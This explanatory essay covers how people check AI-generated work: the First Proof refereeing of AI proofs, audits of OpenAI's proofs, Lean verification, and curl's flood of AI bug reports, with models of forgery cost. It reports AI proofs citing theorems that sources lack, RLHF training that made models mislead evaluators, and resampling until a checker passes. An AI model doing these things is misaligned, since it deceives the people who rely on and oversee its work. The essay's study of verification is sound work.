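First Proof is a project by mathematicians to test how well AI systems can prove research-level statements. *First Proof* (2026) introduced it in February with ten questions that had come up in the organizers' own research. The organizers had solved the questions but not published the proofs, so no AI system could have copied the proofs. Anyone could try the problems for a week, and the organizers did not grade the answers. Some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*. OpenAI at first thought one of its attempts was probably right, but reassessed it after experts criticized it.

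The second round had formal grading. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and ran four AI systems on them for up to 24 hours without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were university-built programs that call commercial models many times: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). Errors on OpenAI's side stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions.

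Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labeled with an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger instead of the system's name. The review was double-blind, but one referee revealed his identity by complaining that a solution cited other people's papers and not his own.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major revisions, the organizers asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician's fix for the error without checking it. A correct and comprehensible solution passed no matter how bad its citations were.

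| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Together, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, but 22 of their 39 solutions failed. The failure rate matters more to someone deciding whether to believe one of these proofs. Momus's developers reported technical faults in its runs, but 13 of the other systems' 29 solutions also failed.

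### What was wrong with the failed proofs

At least five of the 22 failed solutions contain an admission that they are incomplete. These are not really false proofs, and a reader who reaches the admission won't be misled.

In at least eight others, the hardest step depended on a citation or a definition that didn't support it. ChatGPT's answer to a geometry problem quoted a theorem that was almost the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Momus made up a definition of another problem's central concept. On a probability problem, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that their cited sources don't contain, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the Moonshot Harness's lemmas.

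Other errors were mathematical. Momus began one proof with two inequalities whose left sides grow with the fourth power of the boxes' size and whose right sides grow with the fifth. Doubling every length multiplies the left side by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size. A reader needs only a little algebra to see this.

ChatGPT made a much subtler mistake in a problem about random processes. Its proof needed a property to hold for every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only for *almost* every starting point, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. Both proofs were wrong, but mathematics undergraduates, for example, would surely accept the second much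 more often.

The referees also noticed that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hard ones, sometimes with a phrase like "standard arguments". A proof can therefore be long and detailed without carefully justifying its hardest steps.

Refereeing took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, if all thirty referees worked both days. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 in total to generate.

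*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the evaluation in First Proof's third round, in October, took into account the burden of reading wrong proofs. Of the five systems, ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three passed four, three and none. These results can't be compared directly with the second round's because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

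### The referees rarely disagreed

The editors' summaries from the second round describe referees making different recommendations on only two of the 39 solutions. For one, a referee called the solution flawless and another wanted minor revisions. For the other, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed.

Agreement like this is less reassuring than it looks. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, although they had instructions to make up their own minds. They could also agree because they all missed the same error. Suppose each referee misses 20 percent of fatal errors. If two referees miss errors independently, only 4 percent of fatal errors will get past both. But if one error in five is too subtle for any referee to find and the rest are obvious, both referees will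 miss the same 20 percent and never disagree.

At least one referee also compared a solution with the contributor's own proof. Knowing the right answer makes some bad proofs easy to reject, such as two of Momus's that reached the wrong answer, but a reader checking an AI proof of an open problem doesn't know the answer in advance.

### The error in OpenAI's proof that wasn't there

Reviewers can also reject a correct step. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results with arguments by an internal model. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these proofs, including an early audit claiming that one proof had a condition backwards.

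That proof is about games in which a referee asks two players separate questions. The players can't communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. If even their best strategy sometimes loses, then when they play n copies of the game at once, their chance of winning every copy ought to shrink exponentially as n grows. This is hard to prove because the players can coordinate their answers across copies.

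One step of the proof picks out copies one at a time:

1. Assume that the players have won all the copies picked so far, and work out their average chance of *losing* one of the others.
2. If that average is above some threshold δ, pick a copy that they lose with a chance above δ, and repeat.
3. Otherwise stop.

Each pick multiplies the chance of winning all the picked copies by less than 1 − δ. If the players win all n copies 1 percent of the time and δ is 10 percent, the process makes at most 43 picks, because 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01. When it stops, the players win the remaining copies at least 90 percent of the time on average, as the rest of the proof requires.

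The early audit objected that the proof used the average chance of winning where it should have used the average chance of losing. OpenAI's manuscript does use the chance of losing, which it writes as the symbol for winning with a bar over it, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The auditors withdrew the objection once somebody looked at the typeset page. They were right that the formula without the bar would be wrong, because with players who always win, the process would never stop until it had used up every copy.

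Later papers support the theorem. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026) states the disputed step with the condition the right way round and uses it to prove a stronger bound than OpenAI's. Jain's *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (October 2026) also proves a stronger bound than OpenAI's, using a different proof.

Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed error in the main theorems of the other nine results, but they do not call this full verification. Three of the ten proofs had only one assessment each. On a proof about the volumes of convex bodies, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because some of the analysis was too compressed to check. The model also formalized all ten results in Lean, but the files specify version 4.32.0, which still had the bug behind the false Collatz proof.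 Anyone who relies on them should recheck them with a later version.

One published human proof gave a wrong condition for a theorem that was essentially right. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes using AI to translate into Lean a theorem behind a famous result about entangled provers. The printed version requires a parameter k to be at least m × d, but a later step requires k to be at least 400 times that. If m and d are both 10, the printed condition allows k = 100, while the proof requires at least 40,000. The error was typographical, and the conclusion holds once the condition is corrected.

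### A false claim in notes for the Fermat project

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and writes the Xena blog, reports a case in which he missed a real error. For one part of the project he needed an account of finite flat group schemes, a type of object in algebraic geometry, so he gave Claude Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers and had them write one together. In July 2026 he sent this account to Logos, which makes a formalization tool.

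The next day Logos told Buzzard that one of the claims was false and gave an explicit counterexample. The AI-written text had described a standard construction wrongly (Xena, 2026, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*). Buzzard had read the document without noticing the error. He is an expert in the area, but he was reading an account of well-known material, which people don't usually check for mistakes.

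Buzzard points out that a counterexample is a much stronger objection than "I don't quite follow this argument". A reader who can't follow a step may lack the background, but a counterexample is a concrete case that shows the claim is false.

A few days later a colleague sent him a 12-page AI-written argument that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics by AI systems and asked for a Lean version. Fable produced one within four hours. Without having to judge the 12-page argument, Buzzard confirmed in less than five minutes that the 1,076-line file stated the right theorem, used only definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library, and compiled.

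### Training on human approval

AI developers often train models on human ratings. If the raters miss an error, the wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one, so training can favor answers whose errors are hard to see.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for such training.) Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems. Training did not make the model better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

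Other researchers later reported serious bugs in the training code, and when they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The 2024 result is weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. The incentive still exists, and the First Proof referees complained of the kind of writing it would encourage, with easy steps explained in detail and hard ones left vague. But First Proof didn't investigate why the systems wrote that way, and human authors do it too.

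### How to measure what experts miss

Expert review is informative even though it is fallible. Suppose 40 of 100 AI proofs are correct, and referees pass 95 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the others. They would pass 38 correct proofs and 6 incorrect ones, so a proof that passes is 86 percent likely to be correct, up from 40 percent before review. First Proof's referees also did more than compare solutions with the known ones. All three referees of one ProofCouncil solution rated it essentially flawless, although its approach differed from that of the problem's contributors.

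The 10 percent in this example is invented. First Proof recorded the referees' decisions, but calculating their false-acceptance rate would also require knowing independently which proofs were bad.

One way to test the referees is to plant false proofs among the real submissions without telling them which they are. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) does something similar for AI graders. One model writes a solution meant to earn a particular score, and another checks that it would earn exactly that. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than those a system makes while trying to be right. It would be better to ask AI systems to prove plausible statements without telling them that the statements are false. Any complete proof they returned would contain an error, and the referees would have to judge it without knowing that the statement was false.

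The experiment would have to be fairly large. If referees rejected all 30 false proofs in a test, their true rate of accepting false proofs could still be nearly 10 percent. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, they would have to reject about 300 in a row, which would take roughly 450 days of expert work at First Proof's pace.

Using past referee reports as an answer key takes less work, but it measures whether a program finds the errors that experts found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof's second-round reports into a test for automatic proof checkers, leaving out Momus's solutions and any on which the referees disagreed. In such a test, a program loses credit for finding an error that every referee missed.

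The remaining option is to formalize the proofs that experts have accepted. Suppose someone did this for the 17 solutions that passed the second round and found that two could not be repaired. If all 22 failed solutions were also bad, the referees would have accepted 2 of the 24 bad proofs, or about 8 percent. Whoever counted them would have to define "bad" beforehand. An error like the missing factor of 400 leaves the theorem unproven as printed, but a referee who let it through would hardly have misled anyone about whether the result was true.

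## How cheaper forgery and better checking change what counts: bug reports to curl

Checking the AI proofs in First Proof took far more effort than generating them. Maintainers of free software have faced the same imbalance since 2023. One of them is Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. He estimates it has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. A serious security flaw in curl could do a lot of damage, so the maintainers look into every report of one.

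Anyone can send a bug report to curl's maintainers, and Stenberg has written about these reports for years. At first, AI systems mostly reported flaws that didn't exist, but later they found real ones.

### Plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist

In 2019 curl began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 64 (15 percent) as vulnerabilities and another 77 as mostly ordinary bugs. The rest were worthless, but the maintainers could usually dismiss them quickly.

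AI made worthless reports more convincing and therefore slower to dismiss, a problem Stenberg summed up as "better crap is worse". On 28 December 2023 a user reported a buffer overflow, in which curl could write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The report was detailed, in good English, and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the overflow and asked the user where it was. The user gave several more invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

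A more elaborate report, from May 2025, described an attack on curl's code for HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol. It included a demonstration program and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. But the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg later said he had wasted far too much time on it.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were AI fabrications, up from roughly 7 percent in his newsletter of 20 December 2024. Only about 5 percent of the submissions were genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people worked on each report for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. If false reports take as long as genuine ones, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every vulnerability it confirmed.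 When 15 percent of reports were genuine, as they were earlier, the figure would have been about 10 to 78.

The false reports rarely fooled the maintainers in the end, but they did harm through the hours spent checking them. The earlier certificate calculation leaves out this harm because checking takes its buyer no time.

Stenberg tried several deterrents. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He considered charging a fee, refundable if the report was good, but thought it too hostile for an open project. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he complained that curl had not yet received any valid reports made with AI help.

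### Real bugs and the end of rewards

The first valid AI-assisted report to curl arrived on 11 August 2025, from a Google team whose AI agent, Big Sleep, searches for vulnerabilities. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that the researcher Joshua Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with the AI tool ZeroPath, and that the security company Aisle sent lists of its own. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 17 October 2025, the maintainers had by then worked through 809 items and fixed about 15 percent of them. Most were small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables. Conventional analysis tools had missed them, in one case for more than a decade.

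Invented reports kept arriving at the same time. The newsletter of 13 December 2025 listed three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, all found by AI tools. But according to the next week's issue, curl received twelve submissions that week through HackerOne, its reporting platform, and confirmed none of them. The use of AI was therefore a poor guide to whether a report was true. Which tool the reporter had used and whether they had checked its output mattered more.

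At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards. Within weeks the flow of reports had "dried out substantially", though in early February Stenberg had thought the change might not make much difference. In March reports surged again, and this time they were good. Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, that invented ones were no longer a problem, and that the maintainers were confirming 15 to 16 percent as vulnerabilities.

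It is hard to say how much the end of rewards contributed, because the project also switched platforms twice within about a month and AI tools were improving. The number of reports then rose without any rewards, so most of the new reporters must have had other motives. Stenberg also believed that many of those who sent false reports thought they were helping.

By mid-November 2026 the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the reward program had produced from 2019 to July 2025. Stenberg says that AI had some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports and that invented flaws have almost disappeared. But the workload has grown so much that the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that others can help assess and fix them.

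### A description and a program that reproduces the flaw

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare circumstances, curl kept using memory it had released, and a malicious server could fill that memory with data that made curl run the attacker's code. Tong's report included a Docker image, which packages a program with everything needed to run it. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

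The false HTTP/3 report also looked technical, but anyone can type a debugger's output without running a debugger. A working reproducer, a program that triggers the flaw, is much harder to fake. The maintainer runs it against her own copy of curl, and if curl has no such flaw, nothing goes wrong. Using her own copy is important because a forger could supply a Docker image containing a copy of curl with the flaw added.

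A reproducer shows that curl misbehaves, but not that the misbehavior is a vulnerability. Under curl's disclosure policy, a small memory leak doesn't count as one. A crash caused by a malicious server usually doesn't either, because such a server could already do similar harm by stalling. A fault probably doesn't count if it results from an application using curl in a way the documentation warns against.

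AI systems often get this judgment wrong. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl for Stenberg, and it listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed". Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that the maintainers agreed with one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. The maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. So 91 percent of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. The maintainers had recently raised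 their standard for the lowest severity level, which probably reduced the second figure somewhat.

Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a report. Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". This doesn't make a false report easier to support, because a flaw that doesn't exist still can't be reproduced. It does make a missing reproducer more suspicious. When reproducers were hard to write, an honest reporter might well have sent a description alone. Now she can usually supply one, so its absence is evidence against the report. (The inference is weaker for flaws that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware.)

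### How the cost of forgery affects a certificate

A false report that once took hours to write now takes seconds. A small change to the certificate example shows what can happen when forgery gets cheaper. Each good is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and an uncertified good sells for 0. Owners of goods worth 100 have genuine certificates, which they can show for free. The owner of a worthless good can buy a perfect forgery for c, the forgery cost.

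Let f be the share of these low sellers who forge. Out of 200 sellers, 100 have genuine certificates and 100f have forgeries, so a certified good is worth 100/(1+f). A low seller gains by forging if that price is more than c.

- If c is above 100, nobody forges, because no certified good sells for that much.
- If c is below 50, every low seller forges. Even when they all do, a certified good still sells for 50.
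- If c is between 50 and 100, low sellers forge until the price falls to c. Setting 100/(1+f) equal to c gives f = 100/c − 1.

At c = 80, the formula gives 25 percent. If fewer low sellers forged, the price would be above 80 and more would forge. If more forged, the price would be below 80 and some forgers would lose money.

| Cost of forging | Share of low sellers who forge | Price of a certified good |
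|---|---|---|
| 120 | None | 100 |
| 80 | 25% | 80 |
| 60 | 67% | 60 |
| 40 | All | 50 |

When a forged certificate costs between 50 and 100, a certified good sells for the cost of the forgery. When a forgery costs less than 50, every seller has a certificate, so it gives the buyer no information.

At c = 80, honest sellers lose 20 each, or 2,000 in total, and the 25 forgers spend the same 2,000 on their forgeries. In the earlier example the forgers kept the money honest sellers lost, but here it is wasted on forging.

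A high forgery cost also keeps certificates valuable when few goods are worth anything. If one good in a hundred is worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and forging costs 80, a certified good is still worth 80. Sellers of worthless goods stop forging once the price falls to 80, so only about one in 400 of them forges. This protection disappears if forging becomes very cheap. At a forging cost of 5, a certified good sells for 50 when half of all goods are valuable, but for only 5 when one in a hundred is.

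Economists have studied the costs of falsifying evidence for decades. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) allow any cost of falsification and call evidence that can be falsified at a cost "semi-hard information". Their examples include families who give false addresses to get into better schools, and doctors who intensify treatment to move a patient up an organ waiting list. The cost in their model can also depend on a person's skill at cheating or discomfort with lying.

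Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a 1989 paper by Lacker and Weinberg, who found that a contract that leads people to falsify can work better than one that prevents it. Suppose, for example, that a school wants to admit the applicants whose true scores are 60 or more. Admission is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and faking costs $100 per point. If the pass mark is 60, applicants with true scores in the 50s will fake their way in. If it is 70, applicants in the 60s will fake the points they lack, but faking would cost anyone below 60 more than admission is worth. The school then admits the applicants it wants, though many of their reported scores are false.

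If AI halves the effort of faking, the pass mark has to rise to 80 to have the same effect, and no pass mark works once faking takes no effort.

A receiver can also ask for several kinds of evidence. Deneckere and Severinov showed in 2022, according to Perez-Richet and Skreta, that this can bring outcomes close to efficient even when misrepresentation takes little effort, as long as each false item takes some. The HTTP/3 report had a description, a demonstration program, setup instructions and debugger output, and an AI system could have written all four in a few minutes.

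### A thousand cheap attempts

The forger in the last example was sure to pass, but usually an attempt can fail. If each attempt costs a and passes with probability q, a forger needs 1/q attempts on average to get one through, so the forgery cost is c = a/q.

Suppose the values in the certificate example are in dollars, an attempt costs 8 cents and q is 0.1 percent. The forgery cost is then $80, a quarter of low sellers forge, and a certified good is worth $80. If an AI system halves the cost of an attempt to 4 cents, the forgery cost falls to $40 and every low seller forges. A certified good is then worth only $50, the same as with no certificates, even though the checker is as accurate as before. q would have to fall to 0.05 percent to restore the old price.

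A false-acceptance rate of 0.1 percent is too high when attempts are this easy to make. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require a false-acceptance rate of about one in 100,000.

Attempts are often not independent, though. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input will keep rejecting a forgery it has rejected once. With a proof checker, we may be unsure whether it has an exploitable bug at all. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent, then 1,000 attempts still have at most a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false acceptance. But if the bug exists and the forger knows how to use it, every attempt can succeed until somebody fixes it. Independent errors and a single exploitable bug can therefore have the same average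 error rate but very different risks.

Forgers can also learn from rejections, which makes later attempts more likely to pass. curl's maintainers explain why they reject a report, and they publish every report once they have dealt with it. This is fair to honest reporters and useful to other projects, but someone who wanted to fool the maintainers could study the explanations.

When people do the checking, a larger number of reports can raise their error rate. curl now receives more than one security report a day, and Stenberg describes maintainers close to their limit. Tired people probably make more mistakes, though curl has no measurements of this. But many reporters use similar AI tools and send detailed duplicates of the same finding, so there may be far fewer different claims than reports.

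### More true claims from the same kind of source

Better AI systems also make more true claims. This can make a mediocre check look much better than it is.

Suppose a checker accepts every true claim and 20 percent of false ones. If an older AI system makes 100 claims and 10 are true, the checker accepts those 10 and 18 of the 90 false ones, so an accepted claim is 36 percent likely to be true. If a newer system makes 100 claims and 60 are true, the checker accepts those 60 and eight of the 40 false ones, so an accepted claim is 88 percent likely to be true.

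The evidence is no harder than before, because a false claim still has a one in five chance of passing. The check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by five for both systems, from 1:9 to 5:9 for the older one and from 3:2 to 15:2 for the newer one. The reader ends up more confident in the newer system's claims only because they trusted it more before the check.

This may not matter to someone deciding whether to act on one ordinary claim, since 88 percent reliability is equally useful wherever it comes from. It matters when the source changes and the reader doesn't know. If the newer system's users switch to a cheaper model that is right only 10 percent of the time, accepted claims go back to being 36 percent reliable, and the check doesn't reveal the drop. A checker that accepts only 0.1 percent of false claims protects the reader much better. Its accepted claims are about 99.9 percent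 reliable with the newer system and still 99.1 percent with the older one.

The share of reports that curl's maintainers confirm fell from 15 percent to about 5 percent and then recovered. During the recovery, they had good reason to take written descriptions more seriously, because most people sending reports had better tools. But a description was still no better at ruling out an invented buffer overflow like the one sent in 2023. Aisle has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else, so its next report deserves careful attention even before anyone reproduces the flaw. A stranger who sends a report in the same format, perhaps using the same AI model, has not earned the same trust.

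### Selecting outputs that pass

The 88 percent figure also depends on the newer system submitting each claim once. Suppose its user keeps generating arguments for each claim until the checker accepts one, and shows only that one. If each argument for a false claim has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, most false claims soon get through.

| Arguments tried per claim | Chance that a false claim passes | Accepted claims that are true, if 10% are true at the start | If 60% are true at the start |
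|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 10% | 60% |

After 20 tries, passing the check is almost no evidence that a claim is true, so the reader can rely only on the share of claims that were true before the check. Her position is even worse if a user wants support for a particular false claim. He can keep asking until the system produces an argument that passes, and the system's overall record of 60 percent is irrelevant to a claim he chose because it was useful to him.

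To interpret a pass, the reader therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it, or to use a check that a false claim will fail however many times someone tries. For the claim that curl misbehaves, running a reproducer on a genuine copy of curl is such a check.

Repeated attempts can still find a fault that is real but unimportant. Stenberg says AI models now try strange sequences of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, often in combinations no application would ever use. A search like that will turn up more and more working reproducers, but a smaller share of them will show a vulnerability. The OSS Scanner results fit this pattern, since 80 percent of its claimed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference is probably due to the maintainers' stricter standard, and part may be because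 people had already found many of the easier vulnerabilities.
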